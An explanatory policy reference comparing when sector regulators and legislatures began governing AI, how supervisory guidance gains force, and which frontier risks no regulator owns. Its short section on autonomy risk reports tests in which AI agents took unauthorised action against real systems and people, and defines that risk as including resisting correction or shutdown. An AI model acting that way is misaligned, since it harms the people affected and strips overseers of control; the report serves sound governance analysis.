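# Which sectors regulate AI first, and which frontier risks that leaves without a regulator

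## Sector regulators, general AI laws and frontier risks

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly in two ways. A sector regulator, a public body with legal powers over one field such as banking, medicines or broadcasting, can apply those powers to the AI that firms in its field use. A legislature can pass a general AI law, a binding law about AI itself that applies across the economy; many sources call such laws "horizontal". In many countries the sector regulators moved first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counted 144 public bodies that help govern general-purpose AI across twenty jurisdictions, none of them home to a company that trains the most capable models. Nearly four in five of those bodies existed before they took on AI work.

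The hard cases involve general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and serve as the basis for many different products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The developer (called the "provider" in EU law) is the company that trains the model, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own work or product. A frontier risk is a severe risk that comes from a frontier model's capabilities, regardless of which product the model is used in.

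In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and other ordinary business. (The OCC now calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order.) Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what examiners may ask about: what the bank designed a system to do, which actions need human review, and how the bank would suspend the system if it failed. Suppose the model behind a bank's chat assistant could also help someone make a biological weapon. Under the framework, an examiner can ask whether the assistant gives customers correct answers but has no way to make the developer test the model for help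 with weapons. The dispute is over who can order that test and whether they need a new law to do so.

### What gives a regulator authority

A regulator's authority has four parts. Its mandate is the purposes the law gives it, such as keeping banks sound. Its perimeter is the firms and activities it has legal power over. A trigger is an event that brings a legal duty into effect, such as a data breach or an application to sell a new medicine. Its powers are what it can do to a firm that does not comply, from demanding documents to withdrawing a licence.

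Brazil's National Council of Justice, which governs the country's courts, issued a binding resolution on AI in the judiciary in 2025. The resolution applies only to the courts, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting adverse events involving generative AI, and provides for corrective action. Schwab and colleagues found only three provisions on serious AI incidents that state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. This resolution is one of them, and the other two are in EU law.

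A public body can lack the jurisdiction, reporting triggers or powers it needs to deal with a frontier risk. A financial supervisor's authority covers only the firms it supervises. Reporting triggers are based on the problems that a regulator's older rules addressed, so even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction, as Schwab and colleagues point out. The UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but it has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit.

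The legal form of a regulator's demands also matters. Guidance, or soft law, sets out a regulator's expectations. It is not law but may carry weight with the firms the regulator supervises. A mild example is the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other US bank regulators in April 2026. It covers banks' statistical models but not generative AI, and it sets no enforceable standards. In the accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised that banks would not face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance. A footnote to the guidance says regulators can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from managing models badly.

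Guidance has more force in the United Arab Emirates, where the central bank issued a note touching on AI in 2026. A licensed institution that ignores the note risks its licence, according to the expert review that Schwab and colleagues commissioned. They attribute the force of such documents to the regulator's existing relationship with the firm, which is already on its register, so the regulator can raise the matter at their next contact. They infer this from legal texts and did not observe how firms behave, but it fits the Emirati case.

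Binding sector rules apply only within one field; the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, for instance, governs online services. A general AI law attaches duties to AI wherever it appears, but it could put all of them on deployers and none on developers. A law can also bind only frontier developers, as a 2025 California statute does. The EU AI Act regulates high-risk uses and places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with additional duties where a model carries "systemic risk". In the Act, that phrase refers to large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, whereas in finance it means a threat to the financial system as a whole. Binding duties of any kind make up only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected.

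### From developer to user

An AI model passes through a chain of organisations between training and use, and a duty works only if it falls on one that can carry it out. For older AI systems, this chain was short. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) observes that the builder of a task-specific system, which predicts a single outcome such as whether a borrower will default, often works closely with the customer. Both know what the system is for, so both can foresee most of the harm it might do.

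More organisations handle a general-purpose model. The developer trains it on very large amounts of data, and a cloud company may host it. Another firm may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a specialised purpose. An integrator then builds it into an application, which a bank, hospital or school gives to staff or customers. The developer may not know about any of these later steps.

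No one in the AI supply chain has a complete view of a system's risks. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users understand best how they will use a system, and therefore how a failure would affect them, but they may be unaware of weaknesses that someone earlier in the chain has identified. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends dividing the work of managing risks according to who has the information and ability to do it. It gives developers the job of assessing early-stage risks, even in systems they do not plan to make available to others.

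The EU AI Act divides responsibilities by role, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system that incorporates it, and the deployer. It argues that some protections belong with the model's provider. For example, limiting a model's capacity to reproduce sensitive training data is more reliable than asking every downstream company to add its own overlapping safeguard.

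The difference between a model and a system therefore matters a great deal. A model is what training produces, and a system is the model plus the other components needed to operate it. Duties on a model fall on its developer, while duties on a system can fall on the integrator or the deployer. Of the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU separates the two in binding law. Elsewhere, it is often unclear whether a rule covers the training of a model, the product that contains it, or both.

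The distinction matters most for capabilities that no single product reveals. A model acquires its capabilities in training, and every system built on it inherits them. A bank that uses a frontier model to draft internal memos will check whether the drafts are accurate and whether they leak customer data. Those checks would not show what information about pathogens the model can provide, and the bank has neither a reason to find out nor the biologists to do it. The OCC suggests that banks classify AI by the consequences of failure and the authority they give it, so a simple program that can start payments may rank above a sophisticated model that only drafts text. This is sensible for a bank regulator, but it doesn't measure what the same model could do for a different user.

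Wang and colleagues argue that harm depends on who uses a model, how they have adapted it and what institution surrounds it, and testing the bare model at the developer's end captures none of these. Their argument is strong for mistakes in lending or legal drafting, but weaker for a capability that would be dangerous almost anywhere the wrong person could get access to it. For severe risks, they accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort.

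### Biological uplift and autonomy risk

Biological uplift is the help a model gives someone in making or using a biological weapon, beyond what that person could do without it. A model gives little uplift by repeating textbook knowledge, but could give a great deal by making up for missing expertise. Wang and colleagues add that carrying out a biological threat would depend on real-world capabilities as well as information.

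Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system takes harmful actions nobody authorised, or resists correction or shutdown. It can arise without a malicious user. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described tests in which AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, took unauthorised action against real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

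### When a public body owns a risk

Plenty of public bodies take an interest in these risks. Responsibility is a narrower matter, and the test for it throughout this reference is a working one, with no standing in law. A public body owns a risk if it has all of the following:

- a mandate that covers the risk
- reach over those who can prevent it
- a trigger that comes before the harm
- power to act

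The timing condition is deliberately strict because a duty to report an incident within 72 hours has a trigger, but it may apply only after the damage is done. That is tolerable when a bank wrongly refuses a loan, since it can reconsider, but much less so when a pathogen is released.

A biased credit-scoring model at a US bank is an easy case. Federal lending law forbids marking applicants down because of their race or sex, and bank supervisors have a clear mandate to examine banks for sound management and compliance with the law. The OCC issued examination guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and withdrew it in April 2026, when it replaced its older guidance on models, but the ban on discrimination did not depend on that document. Morrison Foerster notes in its summary of the newer framework that AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations.

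Supervisors also have authority over the party that can prevent the harm. The bank can compare the model's scores across groups of applicants, have the model corrected or stop using it. Even if an outside vendor built the model and keeps the code secret, the bank can have it tested and monitor its results. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators describe both as sound practice.

The trigger also comes in time to prevent harm. The ban applies when the bank handles an application, before it refuses anyone, and banks generally validate a model, checking that it performs as expected, before first using it. The guidance allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, in which case a bank might limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

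Supervisors cannot punish a bank simply for ignoring guidance, but they can still act on the discrimination itself. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, makes a similar case about banks' AI as a whole, arguing that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules but examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

The credit-scoring model therefore passes on all four parts. Supervisors may still miss a biased model, but looking for one is clearly their job. The case is easy because the harm arises from a decision the bank itself makes, inside the regulatory perimeter, and the bank's own records can expose it. Biological uplift and autonomy risk have neither feature to the same degree, and even people who agree about credit scoring disagree about these risks.

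One view is that sector regulators are enough, because AI causes harm through particular uses and these regulators already know the uses in their fields. Another is that a separate law should cover the developers of the most capable models, because they can find and limit a dangerous capability before anyone else has the model. A third is that governments should build on existing sector regulators and connect them to one another and to the technical bodies that test models, so that a warning from one body leads to action by another.

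## Which sectors acted first

All three views assume that sector regulators already have some experience with AI. The usual account is that regulators of finance, health and media gained it first, years before any legislature passed a general AI law. This is hard to test because banks used statistical models, and hospitals used software that reads X-rays, long before the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in any rule. The date of the first instrument depends on whether an instrument must name AI to count, and whether discussion papers count as well as binding rules.

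For each of eight jurisdictions, the table below lists an early instrument that applies to a single sector, next to the first general AI law. It includes instruments of any legal form that name AI or machine learning, except rules on self-driving vehicles.

| Jurisdiction | Early AI instrument for one sector | Sector and legal force | First general AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Guideline on reviewing AI medical devices, November 2017 | Health; guidance | AI Framework Act, passed December 2024, in force January 2026 |
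| China | Article on AI in asset-management rules, April 2018 | Finance; binding | No single act; measures on generative AI, in force August 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Code of conduct for data-driven health technology, September 2018 | Health; guidance from a ministry | None |
| Singapore | FEAT principles, November 2018 | Finance; guidance | None; non-binding framework, January 2019 |
| India | Securities regulator's circular on reporting AI use, January 2019 | Finance; binding | None |
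| United States | Discussion paper on machine-learning devices, April 2019 | Health; consultation | None at federal level |
| European Union | Dutch central bank's principles, July 2019 | Finance; discussion paper in one member state | AI Act, proposed April 2021, in force August 2024 |
| Brazil | Resolution on AI in the courts, August 2020 | Courts; binding | None; a 2023 bill was still in committee in July 2026 |

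The sector instrument came first in every row, but only South Korea and the EU have since passed a general AI law, so they are the only places where the two dates can be compared. South Korea's device guideline preceded its Framework Act by seven years. The order in the EU is less clear, because the Dutch paper came out 21 months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, but the EU's own insurance authority published its expert group's AI principles in June 2021, two months after the proposal.

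China and Singapore are hard to classify. China's 2023 measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in any field. *Key Regulatory Developments for AI in Finance*, a survey by CGAP, a financial-inclusion group based at the World Bank, counts China among the jurisdictions with binding cross-sector rules. Schwab and colleagues class one of Singapore's three binding instruments as cross-sector. But of the twenty jurisdictions they cover, they find that only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide duties on developers to assess risks.

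Finance accounts for four of the rows, health for three and the courts for one. Media accounts for none.

### Finance

The table omits the oldest relevant guidance in finance because that guidance never mentions AI. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on the models that banks use to approve loans, value assets and calculate how much capital they need. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7, applied to every banking organisation that the Federal Reserve supervised, although a small bank with few models could do less than a large one. The OCC had issued a forerunner, on model validation, in May 2000.

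The two agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A machine-learning system that scores loan applicants meets this definition, but a chatbot fits it poorly because it produces text rather than quantitative estimates.

SR 11-7 dealt with losses that can arise when a model contains errors or when a bank uses a sound model for something its designers never intended. Under the guidance, developers of a model that predicts mortgage defaults, for example, should write down the theory behind it, compare it with alternatives and check that the data resemble the bank's own borrowers. They should then test the model with extreme values and unusual market conditions to find out when its predictions become unreliable.

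The bank should also subject the model to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed and objective people who can get it changed. According to the Federal Reserve and the OCC, these critics need incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose pay depends on launching the model lacks the incentive to criticise it, and a junior analyst whom managers can ignore lacks influence. The agencies also warned that staff who use a model are unreliable critics because they are less likely to question results that favour them.

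This gave banks a method for finding faults in their models, but set no standard for how accurate or fair a model must be. Because the method did not depend on how a model worked, it could cover machine learning without a rewrite.

Guidance that named AI came seven years later, on 12 November 2018, when the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). It developed them with a committee of senior industry figures, according to the announcement in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles To Promote Responsible Use* (2018). *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from the international financial inclusion initiative FIGI, reproduces the full wording. Under the first principle, AI-driven decisions should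 not systematically disadvantage any individual or group unless the firm can justify them. Under the second, a firm should be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs.

*Meet FEAT* (2018), a note by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes Singapore's FEAT principles as probably the first AI guidelines from any central bank or financial regulator. China arguably acted earlier, in April 2018, when its central bank and other financial regulators issued rules on asset management. One article requires firms that manage money with AI to report the main parameters of their models to the supervisor. That article is binding, but it is a small part of a long rule, whereas Singapore's whole document is about AI and data analytics. In January 2019, India's securities regulator issued a circular requiring brokers and other intermediaries to report the AI systems they used.

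Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, surveyed banks in the third quarter of 2019 and found that many were adopting AI or planning to. On 1 November it sent them its twelve *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under these principles, a bank's board remains accountable for every decision AI makes on the bank's behalf, and the bank may not excuse itself by calling the system a black box. Banks should validate a model before using it, keep audit logs, vet outside vendors, and be able to suspend a system quickly and fall back on people or conventional processes.

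The HKMA kept the principles general because it thought rigid requirements might hold back the technology. Even so, it told banks it expected them to take the principles into account. Four days later, the HKMA (2019) issued a companion circular on consumer protection, including clear and understandable consent to the use of personal data.

The Dutch central bank was more tentative. In July 2019 it published van der Burgt (2019), *General principles for the use of Artificial Intelligence in the financial sector*, which grouped its principles under soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency. Soundness mattered most to a supervisor of banks' finances. The paper warned of systemic financial risk if many firms adopt identical or similar AI systems. But it was a discussion paper that gave a "preliminary view", invited comments until October and left open whether regulators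 needed to respond. Also in July, the central bank and the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, offered insurers ten points to consider.

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, published a study in 2018, consulted on the findings, and then turned the results into a 16-page paper of principles, according to Finextra's *BaFin sets out supervisory principles for big data and AI*.

The early start in the United States did not extend to generative AI. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI on the ground that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI remain covered. Banks are to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for anything outside the guidance.

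The agencies also now expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. They kept the principle of effective challenge from the 2011 guidance.

In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) issued *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* to every bank it authorises. The guidance builds on the principles in the HKMA's 2019 circular on consumer protection.

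### Health

Health regulators also dealt with AI before they called it that. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and in 2012 it issued guidance on how manufacturers should test such products. The software looked for patterns in images, as many AI products do today, but the FDA treated it as a medical device.

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety was the first regulator in the table to name AI. Its November 2017 guideline explained how it would review medical devices that use AI and large datasets. Five months later the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image.

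In April 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper on a problem that older devices had rarely posed. A regulator approves a particular product, but a manufacturer may want to keep retraining a machine-learning model on new data. Requiring a new application for every update would slow improvements, but without any further review the product on sale could come to differ from the one the FDA had reviewed. The FDA proposed that manufacturers describe in advance the changes they planned and how they would test them. Congress wrote a version of this into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans two years later.

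In October 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts agreed on ten principles for developing medical devices that use machine learning. The World Health Organization issued six ethical principles for AI in health in June 2021. In January 2024 it issued guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images and other data as well as text. It has no power to enforce the principles or the guidance.

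A device regulator's guidance has more force than most of the early finance documents because it explains how to pass a review that the law requires before sale. The Dutch central bank's paper was not tied to any such review, and a bank that disagreed with it could send in a comment.

That checkpoint applies only to software whose maker intends it for a medical purpose. A company that sells a language model to interpret scans needs authorisation, but a general chatbot can fall outside device law even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. South Korea issued a guideline on generative AI medical devices in January 2025. The FDA eased its oversight in January 2026 by revising its guidance on software that supports clinicians' decisions. It said it would not enforce device requirements against some products that give a single recommendation.

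Singapore's health ministry and Health Sciences Authority addressed general-purpose models in 2026. Three of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues recorded there focus evaluation on the model itself, which is rare in sector rules, but none is enforceable.

### Media

China is the strongest example of early AI regulation in media. In November 2019 its internet, culture and broadcasting authorities issued joint rules on online audio and video. Anyone who used deep learning to produce or spread fabricated recordings had to label them, and nobody could use the technology to make or spread fake news. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They require services that can sway public opinion to file details of their algorithms with the government, and they let users turn off personalised recommendations. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023.

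Whether these are media rules is debatable, because the recommendation rules also cover shopping sites and the apps that assign orders to delivery drivers. CGAP cites China's algorithm registry as an example of binding regulation across sectors. Classifying the same rules as media regulation would make that sector look early, whereas CGAP's classification would date China's cross-sector regulation from 2022.

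In other countries, the early rules came from legislatures and electoral authorities. In September 2019, a Texas law made it a crime to create and distribute a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with the aim of injuring a candidate or influencing the result. Since January 2024, South Korea has banned campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before an election. Brazil's electoral court banned campaign deepfakes a month after South Korea's ban began. As Schwab and colleagues point out, a 2026 Brazilian resolution puts duties on those who distribute synthetic campaign material but not on the developer of the model that produced it.

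Press and broadcasting bodies asked for less. Finland's press council, a self-regulatory body, advised newsrooms in 2019 to tell readers about automated and personalised news. In April 2023 Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, reminded broadcasters that its existing code already applied to synthetic media. Neither statement created a new legal duty.

### Transport, courts and data protection

The usual list of three sectors omits transport, which acted before all of them if we count only rules that name AI. In June 2011, two months after SR 11-7, Nevada passed a law on autonomous vehicles that defined artificial intelligence. The UK's transport ministry published a code of practice for testing driverless cars in 2015. Singapore amended its Road Traffic Act to allow trials in 2017, a year before the FEAT principles. If the table had included self-driving vehicles, transport would have replaced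 health in the American and British rows and finance in the Singaporean row.

Brazil's first entry is a resolution on AI in the judiciary, which the National Council of Justice adopted in August 2020, five years before the binding resolution with the 72-hour reporting deadline. A court system can regulate itself without waiting for a legislature or consulting an industry, so this is weak evidence of how quickly Brazil's regulators dealt with private companies.

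Data-protection law challenges the usual account more seriously, because it covers automated decisions in every sector. A 1978 French law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions made by automated processing alone. Its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018.

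Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls the GDPR "perhaps the first regulation of AI". Under the GDPR, people whose applications for credit or benefits go through an automated system are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Nevada law is an earlier candidate, but Hadfield's example shows how broad data protection already was. A Dutch bank using AI to refuse loans in 2018 had GDPR duties more than a year before the Dutch central bank published its discussion paper.

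Data-protection authorities also adopted principles early. At an international conference in October 2018, three weeks before Singapore published FEAT, they adopted a declaration on ethics and data protection in AI. It set out six guiding principles and called for common international governance principles (Cassidy, Birch and colleagues, 2019). Hadfield cites a count of 84 statements of AI principles worldwide by 2019, mostly from industry and civil society.

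### Counts of rules and guidance

Several groups have counted AI instruments by sector, which gives a wider view than the table's eight rows. CGAP searched for AI rules in more than a hundred jurisdictions. As of February 2025, at least 50 had issued AI guidelines for financial institutions, 31 had binding rules that applied across sectors, and 85 had non-binding ones. Some of the 85 also had binding rules.

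These totals cover a single month, so they don't show which came first in a country that has both finance guidance and a general law. Assuming CGAP drew all three counts from the same list of jurisdictions, at least 19 of the 50 with finance guidance had no binding cross-sector rules, because only 31 jurisdictions had such rules. In those places, finance guidance came before binding general rules. On the same assumption, at least 35 of the 85 with non-binding cross-sector rules had no finance guidance. If CGAP counted each EU member state separately, a single law would account for 27 of the 31 jurisdictions with binding rules.

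CGAP's finance category is also broad, covering ethical principles, supervisors' statements of their views and questionnaires asking banks how they use AI. Binding rules are the exception. Qatar, for instance, requires financial firms to get approval before launching an AI tool, and Mauritius created a licence for firms that give automated financial advice. CGAP concludes that AI regulation in finance is still at an early stage.

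*Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), published by the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, seems to contradict the idea that finance led. It found that many national authorities had adopted cross-sector AI policies, while financial authorities had been "less active" in developing specific regulations. Most financial authorities had issued none, largely because existing financial rules already covered the main risks. An early 2024 survey of 49 jurisdictions by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development also found that most respondents did not plan new rules on AI in finance.

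Much of the disagreement with CGAP comes from what each group counted. Crisanto and colleagues separate regulations from high-level principles and from explanations of how existing rules apply, while CGAP's count of 50 can include all three. They also note that few jurisdictions had cross-sector AI policies "a few years back". This is consistent with financial regulators acting early, in 2018 and 2019, but issuing only principles, and with other parts of government overtaking them by 2024.

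Evidence from the United States seems even less favourable to finance and health. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI. It records which of 14 sectors each document mentions and counts how many of those mentions come with a detailed description of governance measures.

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Share of the 684 | Mentions with detailed measures |
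|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 69% |
| Information (includes media) | 310 | 45% | 45% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 39% |

Finance had the widest gap between its vulnerability to AI risks and the attention it received. A panel of 272 experts gave it a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of 24 types of AI risk. Yet only a fifth of the documents that discuss fraud, scams and targeted manipulation mention finance.

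The study's figures show that since 2020 federal policy specifically about AI has dealt more with the government's own work than with banks or hospitals. This does not show that finance and health acted late. The study covers documents from January 2020 to January 2026, which leaves out SR 11-7 and the FDA's discussion paper, both earlier, and SR 26-2, which came later. The archive behind it also generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about AI, and Hung and colleagues acknowledge that such laws heavily regulate finance and health care. They used a language model to classify the documents, after comparing several models with human reviewers on only six documents.

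These studies all cover AI in general, but Schwab and colleagues looked only at instruments aimed at general-purpose AI, which makes their work the most relevant to frontier models. Five researchers searched official sources in twenty jurisdictions in June and July 2026 and had outside experts check the results. They included an instrument if it defined general-purpose AI or a branch of it, such as generative AI, or if it responded to risks specific to such models. They found 101 instruments containing 382 provisions. Of these, 25 instruments, containing 97 provisions, each govern a single sector.

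| Sector | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Financial services | 21 |
| Digital services | 17 |
| Criminal law | 12 |
| Elections | 11 |
| Courts | 10 |
| Child safety | 9 |
| Health | 8 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 |
| Market competition | 4 |

Finance has the most provisions of any single sector, but the ranking depends on how the researchers divided the sectors. Digital services, elections and children's safety all involve what people see online, and together they have 37 provisions, well ahead of finance. Health is near the bottom with eight provisions, all from Singapore.

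Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no sectoral instrument. Of the 144 public bodies in the study, 53 are ministries or departments, the most common type, while 33 are sector regulators and 15 are data-protection authorities.

The five finance instruments, from India, Israel, South Korea, the UAE and the UK, all date from 2025 or 2026, after the EU had passed the AI Act. South Korea's 2026 financial guidelines, which consolidate earlier ones, came after its general AI law. In the other four countries, which had no general AI law, finance still acted before the legislature, but through guidance, a joint statement by regulators or, in India's case, a committee's recommendations.

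### How much of the claim survives

Sector bodies acted before legislatures. By August 2020, at least one sector body in each of the eight jurisdictions had published something about AI, while none of the eight had a general AI law in force. Finance and health were among the earliest sectors to act, though transport was ahead of both in several countries and European data-protection law was decades older. Media counts as an early sector mainly because of China and the early laws on election deepfakes.

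The claim that finance and health regulators acted first is weaker if "acted" means making binding rules. China and India imposed binding rules on financial firms early, and device regulators could keep unapproved products off the market, but most other early documents from finance and health bodies were principles or requests for comment. The claim is weakest for general-purpose models. The EU legislated for their developers before most financial regulators had published anything about such models, and the US banking agencies, which had supervised models for fifteen years, left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance.

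## Why finance, health and media acted early

Most of the early documents from finance and health bodies were guidance, and they came before any general law partly because guidance takes less work to issue than a binding rule. A US agency must publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them at length before it can make a binding rule, but it can issue guidance without doing any of that. In *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018), submitted to a congressional committee, the Yale law professor cited estimates that agencies' guidance runs to twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as their regulations. One drug company executive told Parrillo that he preferred to know what the FDA was thinking "rather than wait twenty years" for a formal rule.

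Firms often ask for guidance, too. A former official at the US securities regulator recalled spending 30 hours a week answering questions by phone. Because answers varied between calls and firms that phoned had an advantage, the agency moved towards publishing general guidance. Banks now want guidance on generative AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says the April 2026 guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

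Guidance tends to precede legislation because it is easier to produce, but that can't explain why some sectors moved before others, since nearly any public body can publish guidance. Education bodies, for example, have issued guidance on AI in classrooms and in student assessment. Schwab and colleagues examined it but recorded no provisions from it because the uses it covered fell below their thresholds for serious harm. Sectors differ more in what happens to a firm that ignores the guidance.

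### How guidance binds a supervised firm

The best evidence on this predates the current wave of AI rules. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Parrillo interviewed 135 people from US agencies, industry and advocacy groups about guidance that was supposed to be optional. Many firms felt overwhelming pressure to follow it, while others felt almost none. Parrillo traced the difference to the structure of each regulatory scheme and found little sign that officials were trying to coerce anyone.

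Banking is one of the strongest cases, partly because a bank needs a charter or licence to operate. Supervisors therefore have a register of the firms they regulate and know how to contact them. The OCC, for example, addressed its April 2026 bulletin on models to the chief executives of all national banks and to all of its own examining staff. A register also makes it easy to survey firms about what they are doing, as the Hong Kong Monetary Authority did with its banks before issuing its 2019 principles.

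Regulators then keep in routine contact with banks. An examination team may spend about three weeks at a bank, reading any internal documents and interviewing any employees it chooses, before holding an exit interview and writing a report. Several agencies may supervise the same bank, so banks commonly get a visit from one of them about once a year, and the largest banks have examiners on site all year.

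An examiner cannot cite a bank just for ignoring guidance. But banking law is so complicated that every bank eventually breaks some rule, and when that happens, the bank wants its examiner to treat the lapse as an honest mistake. Following guidance is a way to earn the examiner's trust. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that a document was "only guidance". In one case, an examiner criticised a bank by citing an article he had written himself for a Federal Reserve magazine. The bank's advisers thought this was improper, but the bank chose not to contest it.

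The agency has formal powers to back the examiner's opinion. A poor examination can lower a bank's confidential rating, which can make it harder to get permission for a merger or a new branch. If the bank doesn't correct serious problems, the agency can fine it, remove its officers or ultimately revoke its charter. Few disputes go that far, and banks sometimes resist. A former consumer-finance consultant thought a bank might defy guidance to protect a line of business worth $100 million, but would probably give way over one worth $10 million or $20 million.

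Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern in guidance on general-purpose AI. Of the 55 provisions they classify as enforceable soft law, 15 are in just four financial instruments, from Israel, South Korea, the UAE and the UK. Each instrument rests on a different body of law: rules against money laundering in Israel, ordinary banking supervision in South Korea, consumer protection in the UAE and operational resilience in the UK. A fifth instrument, from India, adds no provisions to the total because an advisory committee wrote it and no supervisor had issued it as an instruction.

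The figure measures who gave the advice, not whether firms followed it. The researchers counted a recommendation as enforceable if the body that issued it had enforcement powers, so financial supervisors were bound to score well. The evidence on how firms behaved is more limited. It includes the expert review of the UAE, where an institution that ignores the central bank's note risks its licence, and Parrillo's interviews, which cover American firms and predate most AI guidance.

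A case from Chile suggests that guidance can sometimes work even when the regulator has no licence it can threaten to revoke. The national consumer agency recommended that companies disclose their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed. This is one person's account, and a label costs a company very little. In the United States, Parrillo's interviewees named consumer protection by the Federal Trade Commission as an area where firms feel less pressure to follow guidance.

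The US workplace safety regulator has so few inspectors that an employer can expect a visit, on average, about once in seventy years. A former official with 29 years at the agency said the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". Large firms with their own safety experts were more attentive.

If the pressure on banks comes from supervision, supervisors should be able to reduce it. US agencies tried to do so in April 2026, when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation joined the OCC in promising not to criticise banks for departing from the new guidance on models, according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Criticism from examiners had given the old guidance much of its force.

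In October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) instead set out good practice and areas for improvement in *AI in financial services* (2026), drawing partly on its supervisory work. The examples are meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). But lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to use both supervision and enforcement to pursue failings it found at more than 200 firms.

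### Approval before sale

A medical device company has an even stronger reason to follow guidance, because it often cannot sell its product until the regulator approves it. Parrillo found that the pressure depends on how much the approval is worth, how unsure the applicant is of getting it, how much a second application would cost, and how long the regulator can delay.

A company that makes software to read medical scans has to decide which patients' scans to test it on and what to compare the results with. If the FDA later rejects the study's design, the company may have to pay for another study while a competitor gets to market. A former FDA official said that companies that ask in advance whether they can depart from guidance often hear "you can, but it will be a review issue". This means they will find out whether the FDA accepts their approach only after they have spent the money. A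 trade association official said that companies seeking approval almost always follow even draft guidance.

Device regulators probably addressed AI so early because manufacturers applied to sell AI products. When a manufacturer applies, the regulator has to decide what evidence would show that the product is safe and effective, whether or not the legislature has taken an interest in AI. South Korea's 2017 guideline addressed that question. Bank supervisors do not have to make a similar decision, since a bank can usually start using a new model without asking first.

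A regulator's leverage can fall sharply after approval. US pesticide makers must register a product before selling it, but most registrations last indefinitely. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said companies do what the office wants before registration, and afterwards are in a strong position to reply, "thanks, we're not interested". Advocates at Public Citizen, a group that monitors the FDA, also thought drug companies' compliance became a serious problem only after approval. The FDA's 2019 proposal that manufacturers describe future changes in advance makes sense because it would let the agency settle those changes before approval, when it has the most influence.

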